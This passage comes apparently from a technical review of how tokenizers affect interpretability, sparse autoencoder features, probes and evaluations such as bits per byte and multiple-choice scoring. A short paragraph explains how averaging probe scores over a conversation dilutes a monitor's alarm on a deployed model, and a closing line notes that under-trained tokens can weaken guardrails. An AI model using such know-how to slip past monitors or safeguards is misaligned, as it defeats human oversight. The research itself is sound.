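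Assembly therefore seems to be needed because input units are smaller than units of meaning. Bytes are an extreme case, but names of several words also require assembly, even when the tokenizer leaves every word whole. The tokenizer determines how much assembly the model has to do and at which positions.

It is uncertain whether the same mechanism assembles words in both kinds of model. Researchers could use Busigin and Pinter's patching method to test this in a flat byte transformer with no hash table or merging phase. They would take pairs of words that differ only in their first letter, copy the attention output at the last letter from one word to the other, and check whether a few early heads again account for most of the effect.

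## What assembly does to features and probes

A model usually forms its representation of a whole word after a few layers, at the word's last token, whether it reads bytes or longer tokens. Most tools for interpreting a model's internals read each position separately. If "northeastern" is split into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, such a tool can find only the beginning of the word at the first three tokens. At `astern`, it may find the fragment or the whole word, depending on the layer.

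One of the most widely used of these tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active units. Given a state h, it computes

f = ReLU(E · h + b)

ĥ = D · f + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of the matrix D is the direction which that feature adds to the rebuilt state ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

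‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the activations)

The first term of the loss rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. A typical autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, with a few dozen active at any position. Researchers hope that each active feature represents something a person can name. But the loss has no term for words, and it weights the state at `he` as much as the state at the end of "northeastern".

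### Features for tokens

Many features track the tokens themselves. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a public set of autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2. They estimated that 35 to 45% of the features mainly rebuild the states of common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild those of common pairs.

Dooms and Wilhelm give two reasons why an autoencoder might memorise short token sequences. The last three tokens of a text determine most of the hidden state, even in GPT-2's later layers. Some short sequences also occur more than a million times as often as others, so an autoencoder can greatly lower its loss by memorising the frequent ones. Single tokens were the most common triggers in early layers, while pairs were the most common in later layers. Dooms and Wilhelm connect this shift with attention, which by the later layers has brought in information from earlier tokens,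 including the other pieces of split words.

Their remedy is to give the autoencoder a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

ĥ = D · f + c + T(t)

Here T(t) is the vector for the current token t. It is initialized to the state that t produces on its own, so the features need to represent only what the context adds. With this table, top-k autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations, reconstructed states as accurately as ordinary ones while using about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features fired on any single token. In a blind rating of 20 features from each kind of autoencoder, average complexity was 3.0 with the table and 1.7 without it, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). Dooms and Wilhelm warn that this sample is small.

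The table accounts for individual tokens but not for words made of several tokens. At the end of "northeastern", it supplies only the vector for `astern`. The probes of Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has by then overwritten much of the information that identified that token. If so, the features have to cancel the table's vector as well as describe the word. Dooms and Wilhelm propose extending the table to longer sequences, which would make it resemble the Engram tables that some language models now contain.

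The share of features that count as token features depends heavily on the definition. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* counts a feature only if it fires on one vocabulary item and its variants. Among 3.5 million features in five models, such features were concentrated in layer 0, which fits the idea that the following layers combine tokens. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that only 0.27% of features in one set of autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B were single-token features.

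The same study measured the effects of removing single-token features. Removing them from early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers as removing them from late layers did. This would make sense if the model assembles words from early token features, but an early layer also has more layers after it to disrupt. The direct effect on the model's output was 13 to 30 times as large for removals in late layers as for removals in early ones.

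### Labels for the wrong unit

Researchers often label a feature by reading the passages where it fires most strongly, with the token it fires on highlighted. A feature that detects a whole word can fire only once the word is complete, so the highlight falls on the word's last token. For the "Trending" neuron that Elhage and colleagues found, that token is "ing". Someone who looked only at the highlights would call it a neuron for "-ing", while someone who read the passages might call it a neuron for trends. A tool that displays the "trends" label wherever the neuron fires would then also attach it to "ing" at the end of very different words.

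The opposite mistake is to describe a feature of tokens as a feature of words. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a feature in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B that appears to detect tokens starting with a lower-case "l". Its strongest examples include the `la` in the Serbo-Croatian word "naplaćuje" and the `li` in the surname "Søli". Neither word starts with "l", so the label "words starting with l" would be wrong, even though it would fit most English examples.

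*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, classes a feature's label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. Better evidence comes from using the label to predict activations on new text, including near misses that should not activate the feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) includes negative examples in the labelling step. A language model receives 30 tokens that belong to a set and 30 that don't, and must state a rule or answer that there is no clear pattern.

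A high average score for feature labels doesn't by itself show that the features reflect what a model learned in training. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which, in several settings, features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models. A likely reason is that even an untrained model gives each token its own embedding, so an autoencoder can find features for tokens, and these are easy to describe.

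### Why a letter feature goes silent

Even a correctly labelled feature may fail to fire where it should. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of single-token words. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's hidden state at the word, then looked for the autoencoder feature that best matched each probe. In layer 3, one feature seemed to detect tokens that start with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such tokens but not on `_short`, although the probe classified `_short` correctly.

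Instead, a feature specific to "short" and its variants fired. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on `_short`, so it added about as much of the "starts with s" direction to the state. Removing this feature greatly lowered the model's preference for the right letter, but removing it had no significant effect when the researchers had first taken the probe's direction out of it. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature adds the "starts with s" direction in place of the general one.

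Absorption follows from the training loss. Let s and w be directions of length 1, at right angles, for "starts with s" and "is the word short". The state at `_short` contains both, so h = s + w. Suppose that the word feature's direction is w + δs, where δ is between 0 and 1, and that the letter feature's activation falls to 1 − δ whenever the word is "short". The rebuilt state is

(1 − δ) · s + 1 · (w + δs) = s + w

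which is exact for every δ. The activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when the letter feature is silent.

In this argument, directions can have any length. Many autoencoders fix the length at 1, so the word feature needs an activation of √(1 + δ²) to rebuild the same state. Total activation still falls, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1, so training still favors absorption. Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption in simulations even when the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

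They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for the correct letter and switching on the feature for another. The answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others, which is consistent with token-specific features encoding the letter in some cases. These experiments don't cover words split into several tokens, but assembly may make absorption more common. Once a model recognises "northeastern" as a unit, an autoencoder can give the word its own feature, which can absorb broader features, such as one for compass directions.

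Chanin and colleagues measured absorption by counting the tokens that meet three conditions: the probe classifies the token correctly, no feature for the letter is active, and removing one other feature, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect. The rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. They applied the measure only up to layer 17, because around layer 18 attention has moved the information about the letter to the position where the model answers. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a standard benchmark, later replaced the removal step with each feature's contribution to the probe, so that the measure works in every layer.

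Absorption looks more like a fault of the usual training method than a limit on all autoencoders. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained the first 2,048 features to rebuild the state by themselves, and did the same with the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The early features have to work without a later feature for "short", so they must keep firing on that word. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary design. Training took about 50% longer, and reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%.

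*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. When a letter feature fails to fire, absorption isn't always the cause. *A Geometric View* found that in some very sparse autoencoders, the features closest to a letter fired on only 9 to 70% of that letter's tokens. These autoencoders had no feature for the letter, so there was nothing for another feature to absorb.

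*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse case, in which a shared direction for fruit replaces separate features for apple, banana and pear. Reducing one kind of absorption does not necessarily reduce the other.

### First token, last token or average

Probes avoid absorption because a linear probe can use the whole state, but the researcher still has to choose which position to read. Suppose two linear probes give the following invented scores on "northeastern", where a score above 1 counts as a yes.

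| Probe | `_n` | `ort` | `he` | `astern` | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word names a compass direction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| Word starts with "n" | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.70 |

The probes detect only the letter at the first token and only the meaning at the last. They detect neither in the average of the token states. Because these probes are linear, the score of the averaged state equals the average of the four scores, so a signal present at only one of n tokens shrinks to 1/n of its size. A researcher can lower the threshold to compensate, but rare words tend to have more tokens, so any single threshold for averaged states treats rare and common words differently.

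With a sparse autoencoder, it also matters whether averaging happens before or after the feature activations are computed. Suppose a feature's activation is the direction score minus 1, or zero if that is negative. Computing the activation for each token and then averaging gives 0.25, while computing it from the averaged state gives zero.

Morand and colleagues found that averaging over a name's tokens works better for reproducing the name, while using the last token works better for finding facts, so the right choice depends on the question.

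*Model Internal Sleuthing* reads the last token of each word in 25 models and six languages. In English, linear probes for inflection, such as tense or number, scored 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth. Probes for the lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share, started at 0.8 to 1.0 and then declined. In Turkish, they fell from 0.95 to 0.25. The paper concludes that models keep inflection accessible while lexical identity fades, but this result may partly reflect the choice to read the last token.

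When a tokenizer splits off an ending such as "ed", the last token is the inflection, so a probe on that token could identify the inflection without any assembly, while information about the base word would have to come from earlier positions. This favours inflection, and could matter most in Turkish, which often adds several endings to one stem. But accuracy on the base word starts high in Turkish, which counts against the simplest version of this objection, since an ending alone wouldn't identify the word.

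A control experiment also casts doubt on the lexeme results. When the researchers gave each word form a random label, the probes learned these labels almost as well as the real ones, so the early lexeme scores may come largely from memorising forms. For inflection, the real labels had a clear advantage of 0.4 to 0.6. Accuracy was also much higher for frequent words, which tokenizers tend to keep whole. Reporting split and unsplit words separately, at more than one position, would help distinguish these explanations.

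The choice of token position can also affect which method appears to perform better. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which classifiers built on autoencoder features outperformed classifiers built on the last token's hidden state. In another study, the apparent advantage of pooled features shrank when the researchers added a baseline that used learned weights to combine the hidden states of all tokens. The two studies differed in other ways, so pooling may not explain the whole disagreement.

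The same choice arises when a probe monitors a deployed model over a whole conversation. If scores are averaged over 100 positions, one position that scores 2.0 adds only 0.02 to the average. Raising an alarm whenever any position exceeds a threshold avoids this dilution, but it makes the false alarm rate depend on how many tokens the tokenizer produces. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless text has a 33% chance of causing at least one when it is cut into 400 tokens and a 55% chance when it is cut into 800.

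### Concepts with no token of their own

A readout that returns single tokens is also limited when the model represents something that has no token of its own, as with the text that hints at a black hole without naming it. Gong and colleagues developed Concept Lens for such cases. It starts from the J-lens, which is similar to the logit lens but first multiplies the state by a matrix J. This matrix records how a small change in the state changes the model's final states, averaged over many texts and over the same and later positions. An analyst who found only `black` near the top of the J-lens's list might conclude that the model was representing a colour.

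Concept Lens finds candidate phrases by giving the model the original text and having it complete promising first tokens from the J-lens list. For example, `black` might lead to "black hole" and "black coffee". Concept Lens then scores each candidate with a vector derived from the model's states over a neutral sentence, after subtracting what those positions normally contain. It doesn't just add up the vectors for the phrase's tokens, because "black hole" and "hole black" would then get the same vector.

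The score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write the phrase, which guards against guessing from the text. On average, the right concept was in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with a variant designed to work better in early layers. A method with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts scored 21.7%, mainly because its list contained only 25.7% of the right answers.

When Gong and colleagues swapped one concept's vector for another's, the answer that fitted the new concept entered the model's top ten in 28 to 61% of trials, depending on the model and lens. With random vectors of the same size, this happened in at most 5% of trials.

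The search for candidates depends on a useful first token. Given the correct first token and the original text, the models completed the concept 89.9% of the time. A token like `black` narrows the search considerably, but `_n` could begin thousands of words, so the method may do worse on split surnames and technical terms than on phrases made of common words.

Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that a prompt can imply a concept that the model never represents, so some of the misses may be correct. Because the text never names the concept, this problem can also occur away from the ends of split words. For example, a model can represent "black hole" at a position where neither of its tokens appears.

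### Comparing models that cut text differently

Researchers also compare features between models, for example to see whether the models have learned the same concepts. Absorption and splitting complicate this even when two autoencoders read the same states, for reasons set out in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026). Where one autoencoder has a single feature with direction d and activation z, another may have several features that share the direction d but are active on different inputs. None of these matches the single feature, but together they add the same vector, z · d. Absorption also leaves the total unchanged where the general and specific properties overlap. Comparing groups of features by their combined contribution is therefore safer than pairing features one to one.

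Comparing models with different tokenizers is also difficult because their token positions don't correspond. Suppose a second model receives "northeastern" as `_north` and `eastern`. Counting letters from the start of the word, Llama 2's four tokens end after letters 1, 4, 6 and 12, and the second model's two tokens end after letters 5 and 12, so the only boundary they share is after letter 12. If we compare states from earlier in the word, one model will have processed more letters than the other, and a difference between the states may reflect only those extra letters.

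This suggests comparing states only where both models have just finished the same stretch of text. Differences can remain even there. A third token added about three layers to assembly in Llama 2, so at a given early layer one model may have assembled the word while the other has not. The tokenizers may also differ in whether a word's last token shows that the word has ended.

Choosing the test words carefully avoids part of the problem. For one test, Gong and colleagues used 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. But such words are common and need no assembly in normal use, so agreement between models on them is little evidence about rare words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* instead reads the last token of each word under each model's own tokenizer. This compares models at the end of the word, but the amount of assembly required can still differ between them.

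A feature for the fragment `ort` would have no counterpart in a model that never receives `ort` as a token. A comparison of the two models' full feature dictionaries would count it as something only one model had learned, even though it reflects only how their tokenizers split words. The TokSuite models differ mainly in their tokenizers, so they could be used to measure how often this happens. A fair measurement would also need a baseline from two autoencoders trained on the same model, since these don't find identical features either.

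### Are the middle layers safe?

One reply is that analysts seldom study the first few layers. If a model has assembled its words by the middle layers, features there should describe words and ideas. The depth of assembly supports this. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, even six-token words in Llama 2 reached the 80% mark within the first 19% of the network. The concentration of single-token features in layer 0 also supports it.

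The reply is less convincing for the features that autoencoders find in practice. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and drew 1,000 features at random from each. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of its ten strong examples shared a meaning or function that no fixed phrase or punctuation rule could explain. Only 17.2% of features from an ordinary autoencoder were high-level, compared with 34.8% from an autoencoder whose input was averaged over 32 to 512 tokens.

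Features for reasoning show the same dependence on particular tokens. Wang and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "wait", both when a model reconsiders its plan and when someone is waiting. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that 30 to 78% of the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and data, got more than half their activation from a few tokens. The highest average was in layer 27 of Gemma 3 12B, far above the layers that assemble words.

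*ScopeSAE* (2026) chose a layer separately for each token and feature. For the group of features covering token-level patterns, syntax and noise, 25.5% of the choices fell in shallow layers, 34.4% in middle layers and 40.1% in deep layers. Some of the choices in deep layers may relate to the token the model is about to write, since the last layers have to turn words back into tokens.

Little of this evidence is about failures to assemble words from tokens. A feature that fires on "wait" in every context may represent a fully assembled word, and even a perfect feature for "northeastern" would fail Wang and colleagues' test for high-level features. Averaging over 32 or more tokens favours topics over individual words, so the gain from averaging doesn't show that word fragments were the problem.

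But depth alone doesn't solve the problem, for three reasons. First, the positions inside a word remain in the sequence, so an autoencoder in the middle layers still has to reconstruct the states at `ort` and `he`. Second, some models assemble words late. GPT-2 XL, for example, took until layer 17 to assemble four-token words. Third, absorption showed no clear pattern across the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and the rate of 0.49 comes from layer 12, in the middle of that model. An analyst who reads the last token in the middle layers of a recent model will therefore probably avoid confusing a fragment with a word, but will still encounter token-bound features and absorption.

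### Checks to run

An analyst can test whether a feature depends on a fragment by feeding the model only that fragment after the start-of-text marker. If a feature labelled "northeastern" fires on `astern` alone, the label is wrong or incomplete. The analyst can also put the same last token at the end of an unrelated word, where a feature for the original word should not fire. If the analyst instead splits the original word in an unusual way, the feature should usually still fire. If it does not, a probe for failed assembly, like Busigin and Pinter's, can help show whether the model recognised the word.

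To check a feature for absorption, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with a linear probe for the same concept. The most informative inputs are those where the probe responds strongly but the feature is inactive. If another feature is active on these inputs and points along the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the concept. If none does, the autoencoder may have no feature for the concept.

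The easiest precaution with probes is to repeat the analysis on each word's first token, its last token and the average over its tokens, and to report results separately for words of one, two and more tokens. A second probe, given only the last token's embedding, shows how much of the result needs no context. A third, given only the number of tokens in the word, shows how much of the result comes from rare words having more tokens.

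Before concluding from a token readout that a concept is absent, the analyst should check how the tokenizer splits the concept's name. If the name takes several tokens, it can't appear whole in the readout, and its first token may be an unrecognisable fragment.

Finally, an experiment that changes a feature should leave everything else in the state alone. Replacing h with the autoencoder's version also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, which may include rare words that have no feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a form that keeps it:

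h′ = h + D · (f′ − f)

where f′ contains the edited activations. Running the same edit on random features, with changes of the same size, shows whether the effect is specific to the feature under study.

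## Evaluations and audits that depend on the tokenizer

Evaluations that use only a model's outputs still depend on its tokenizer. The loss on a text is a sum over tokens, the end of a prompt always becomes a token boundary, and many multiple-choice tests score a single token. Changing any of these details can change the result even if the model stays the same.

### What bits per byte measures

Loss per token makes models with longer tokens look worse, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Bits per byte, the measure in Meister's experiments, corrects for this with the number of tokens per byte:

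bits per byte = total loss ÷ bytes = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss ÷ tokens)

Many papers call this measure independent of the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo test that description on untrained models. Such a model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so every token costs log₂ V bits and

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂ V

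An untrained model that guesses uniformly over a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, with an average of four bytes per token, scores 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 bits per byte. An untrained model that guesses uniformly over the 256 possible single bytes scores 1 × 8 = 8 bits per byte. The tokenized model therefore needs less than half as many bits, although neither model has learned anything.

The tokenizer provides this head start. Byte-pair encoding gives common strings their own tokens, so picking tokens at random produces common strings more often than picking bytes at random does. A vocabulary built without using the data has no such advantage. If it contains every possible block of k bytes, each token takes 8k bits to encode and covers k bytes, which gives 8 bits per byte for any k.

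Schaeffer and Koyejo computed the untrained score for every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million on English web text. The score was lowest at 24,114 tokens, with 3.24 bits per byte, and rose to 3.93 at the largest size. The lowest score came at 504 tokens for Hindi, 8,271 for computer code and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese they found no minimum within that range. The score also depends on the tokenization algorithm. At a vocabulary of 200,000, published tokenizers made with SuperBPE and ordinary byte-pair encoding differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

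Training must remove most of this head start. Hwang and colleagues' tokenized model reached about 0.76 bits per byte, so two models at that level couldn't differ by 0.88. We therefore can't use the untrained scores to work out how much of the difference between two trained models comes from the head start. But a byte model does have to improve more to reach the same score, which may be part of the reason that Wang and colleagues' byte models did worse than subword models given the same training compute.

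### Why a lower loss need not mean a better score

Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared bits per byte with task scores, using 102 of the models published with TokEval, which cover 85 tokenizers. For each benchmark, they correlated the models' loss on the benchmark's own text with their scores. If a lower loss always went with a higher score, the correlation would be close to −1.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation |
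|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Write short Python programs | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Complete Python functions | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | −0.30 |

Noise explains part of this weakness. The scores vary only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as across repeated training runs. If these figures compare standard deviations, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about −0.55 on the noisiest benchmark and −0.91 on the least noisy. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because BLiMP is the least noisy of the four benchmarks and has the weakest correlation.

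A better explanation is that the loss charges for things that accuracy ignores. On a multiple-choice question, the cost of the right answer splits exactly into three parts:

cost = −log₂ P(the response is one of the options)
 − log₂ P(it is the right option, given that it is an option)
 − log₂ P(it has this exact wording, given that it is the right option)

Schaeffer and Koyejo call these the format, decision and rendering terms. Suppose one model gives the four option letters 80% of its probability in total, including 40% on the right one, and another gives them 20%, including 10% on the right one. The negative log probability of the right answer is 1.32 bits in the first model and 3.32 bits in the second. The decision term is one bit in both, because each model puts half of its probability for the letters on the right one. The whole difference is in the format term, which doesn't affect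 accuracy.

They measured the format and decision terms in 49 published models on four benchmarks, scoring either the option letter or the full text of the answer. Each option had only one accepted wording, so the rendering term was zero. In all sixteen combinations of model set, benchmark and scoring method, the format term accounted for more than half of the change in loss across tokenizers. The eight combinations scored on letters are weak evidence, because every model performed at chance on them and the decision term could therefore vary little. When the full text was scored, the decision term accounted for 3 to 46% of the change.

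The rendering term matters when many responses are equally good. For example, two programs can pass the same tests, but the loss on a reference solution penalises a model for assigning more probability to the other program.

Perhaps a better measure would avoid these problems. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three of the following properties:

- With the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score.
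- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models with different tokenizers get the same score.

To see why, suppose two untrained models, A and B, give different probabilities to texts because their tokenizers differ, and real text follows A's probabilities exactly. A third model, C, could use A's tokenizer but give texts the same probabilities as B. A scores better than C by the first property, and C scores the same as B by the second. A therefore scores better than B, which violates the third property.

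Bits per byte lacks the third property. Subtracting the score of the matching untrained model adds it but loses the second, because two models with identical predictions can then get different scores. Bits per byte is therefore the right measure for finding which combination of model and tokenizer compresses a text best. Subtracting the untrained score measures how much training has improved each model.

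Another popular measure compares a model's loss with that of a predictor that uses only each token's frequency. A 2024 study supported it by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. But that study pooled models of different sizes, and larger models do better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the effect of size, the correlation fell to 0.057.

### Where the prompt ends

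A prompt can also end in the middle of what would have been a single token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Hello wor", which OLMo 2 1B's tokenizer splits into `Hello` and `_wor`. The model gives the obvious continuation, `ld`, a probability of about 0.0005. If the prompt is only "Hello", the model gives `_world` a probability of 0.03, about sixty times as much, even though the shorter prompt contains less information.

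The tokenizer always turns " world" into one token, so `_wor` followed by `ld` never appears in training. The token `_wor` is therefore good evidence that the word is not "world". That inference is sensible for normally tokenized text but wrong for a prompt that stops mid-word. A trailing space causes the same problem, because in English the space usually belongs to the first token of the next word. The 2024 paper *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* demonstrated this with GPT-2.

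Poor word assembly is unlikely to be the cause, since Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models handled whole words fairly well even when they were split into unfamiliar tokens. Here, part of the word is missing, and the model has to complete it with a token that never followed the existing ones in training.

English prompts that end with a complete word and no trailing space avoid the problem, but ending at a complete word is less reliable in other kinds of text. In *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how often word boundaries fall inside a token. For code, they used the point after each punctuation mark instead of word boundaries.

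| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 68.1% |
| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 25.1% |

They then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition, stopping at one of these boundaries. Accuracy fell by 60 to 95% compared with stopping at the previous token boundary, and larger models did no better. For example, the Chinese for "is a" is a single token in Qwen's tokenizer. When the supplied text ended at "is", Qwen3 32B left out the "a" and continued with the noun. These models can easily repeat a sentence, so an evaluator who treated such results as a measure of their ability would badly underestimate them.

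One remedy, called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose again, provided that its choice matches the removed letters. An exact remedy works with the probabilities of texts instead of tokens:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + continuation) ÷ P(text begins with prompt)

Each probability on the right is the summed probability of the canonical token sequences that begin with the given text, including those whose last token extends past the end of the text. Suppose that after `Hello` the token `_world` has a probability of 0.03, and all other continuations starting with " wor" have a total probability of 0.01. The probability of "ld" after "Hello wor" is then 0.03 ÷ 0.04, or 75%.

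There are far too many token sequences to list in general. Hayase and colleagues make the sum cheap by using the fact that byte-pair encoding needs only a little of the following text to settle where it cuts. Only the last few bytes of a prompt are therefore uncertain. On prompts of 100 characters, their method needed the model to process 0.72 extra tokens on average. They tested how often the most likely next character was right in OLMo 2 1B for English and Qwen3 1.7B for Chinese:

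| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Token healing | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Exact conversion | 81.6% | 52.7% |

Without correction, the loss on the next English character was 6.94 bits, not far from the 8 bits of a random guess among all bytes. With the exact method, it was 0.87 bits, close to the model's 0.85 bits per character on its own tokens. These prompts ended at random characters, usually inside a word, so the uncorrected loss would be much lower on ordinary English prompts. The method is exact only if one ignores the small probability that models give to non-canonical sequences. In Xu and colleagues' repetition task, the method raised accuracy to 100%, while token healing had mixed results.

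Converting a model to bytes in this way preserves the probability of each text, so bits per byte still favors some tokenizers over others. An untrained model keeps the advantage that its tokenizer gives it.

### The space before the answer

Evaluators often end a multiple-choice prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters. They can score `_D`, a token that includes the preceding space, or put the space at the end of the prompt and score `D`. Both conventions appear in published studies. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared them on 15 models with MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

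| Model | Space at the end of the prompt | Space joined to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17% | 71.31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

Every model did better when the space was joined to the letter, although the gain was not significant for Gemma 3 12B or one of the Mistral models. The top-scoring model also changed from Llama to Qwen. Most differences on MMLU were below three points, but Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a passage.

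A test with numbered options confirms that the tokens cause the difference in accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer always separates a space from a following digit, so both conventions produce the same tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.21% either way. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

The separate space must affect the choice between options, because accuracy changes. If it only made all four letters less likely by the same factor, the format term would change but accuracy would not. The space also affects the model's confidence. In Gemma 3 4B, using the joined token reduced the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 7.40 to 1.74 points.

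*Mind the Gap* recommends the joined token because it gives consistently better results. A higher score alone is a poor reason to choose a scoring method. A better reason is that the canonical split of "Answer: D" uses the joined token, so the model learned this form in training.

The same issue arises when a program requires a model to answer in a fixed format. *Lost in Space* (2025) found that results differed substantially between output formats, including between labels with and without a leading space. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a 2026 study of automatic grading, adding up to two spaces to the start or end of a prompt produced very different documents. This is weaker evidence of a problem, because one different token early in a long text can change everything after it without making the text worse.

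Spaces can also create false differences when a scorer compares tokens directly. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes models that replace `_February` with `February`, or `_Saturday` with a separate space and `Saturday`. After the usual clean-up of spaces, the text is the same but the tokens differ, so the scorer would record a change that readers can't see.

### Under-trained tokens

A model learns a token's embedding from text that contains the token. Developers often build the tokenizer from a different, smaller set of text than they use to train the model, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo call these tokens "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for tokens that clearly never occurred in training.

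Byte-pair encoding creates some of these tokens. In the earlier example with a four-word corpus, it builds `lo` first and then merges it with `w` to make `low`. Once the tokenizer has learned `low`, it never outputs `lo` for any word in that corpus, but `lo` stays in the vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found another source in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, where 44% of the under-trained tokens were variable names or parts of them. The paper attributes many of these to tokenizers that fit a few large code repositories too closely.

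Such a token can make a model fail at a task as simple as repeating a word. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

Anyone with a model's weights can search for candidates. Most training procedures shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay, and the training data push the useful weights back up. If the model has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, the input embedding of a token that never occurs gets no such push. Its length after T steps is then

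starting length × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where η is the learning rate at each step and λ the strength of the decay. With a constant η of 0.0003 and λ of 0.1, about 5% of the original length remains after 100,000 steps. The output table behaves differently, because every row of it affects the probabilities at every position and so keeps receiving updates.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) checked this on OLMoE, a model with public training data. None of the 251 tokens with near-zero embeddings occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, and every token that occurred had an embedding of ordinary length. The sample is a small part of the data, so some of the 251 could have occurred in the rest.

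Bytes can be used to check the method because thirteen of the 256 byte values can't appear in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, so a model should never encounter them. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined the upper half of the byte values in four models, including Qwen3.8-27B, and found that exactly those thirteen had unusually short embeddings.

In other models, the length of a token's embedding is an unreliable sign of whether the token is under-trained. OLMo 2's developers exempted embeddings from weight decay, so it doesn't shrink the embeddings of unused tokens. Models that share one table for input and output keep updating every row, including those of unused tokens. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) found that the shortest embeddings in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro belong to frequent tokens. Land and Bartolo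 use different indicators for different architectures and confirm which candidate tokens are under-trained by prompting the model.

Finke's results support the need for prompting. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, mostly reserved tokens and unusable bytes. But when Finke tested the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings, many of them phrases from spam and adult websites, OpenAI's models failed all four attempts to translate some of them. Claude 4, the control, always succeeded, so the phrases themselves were not too hard.

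*GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs under-trained tokens in a finished model by splitting them into other tokens. The model may then be able to assemble from familiar pieces a word that it never learned as a unit. A model's safety behaviour can also vary with how a text is split, and Land and Bartolo list weaker guardrails among the risks of under-trained tokens.

### When the tokenizer is secret or changes

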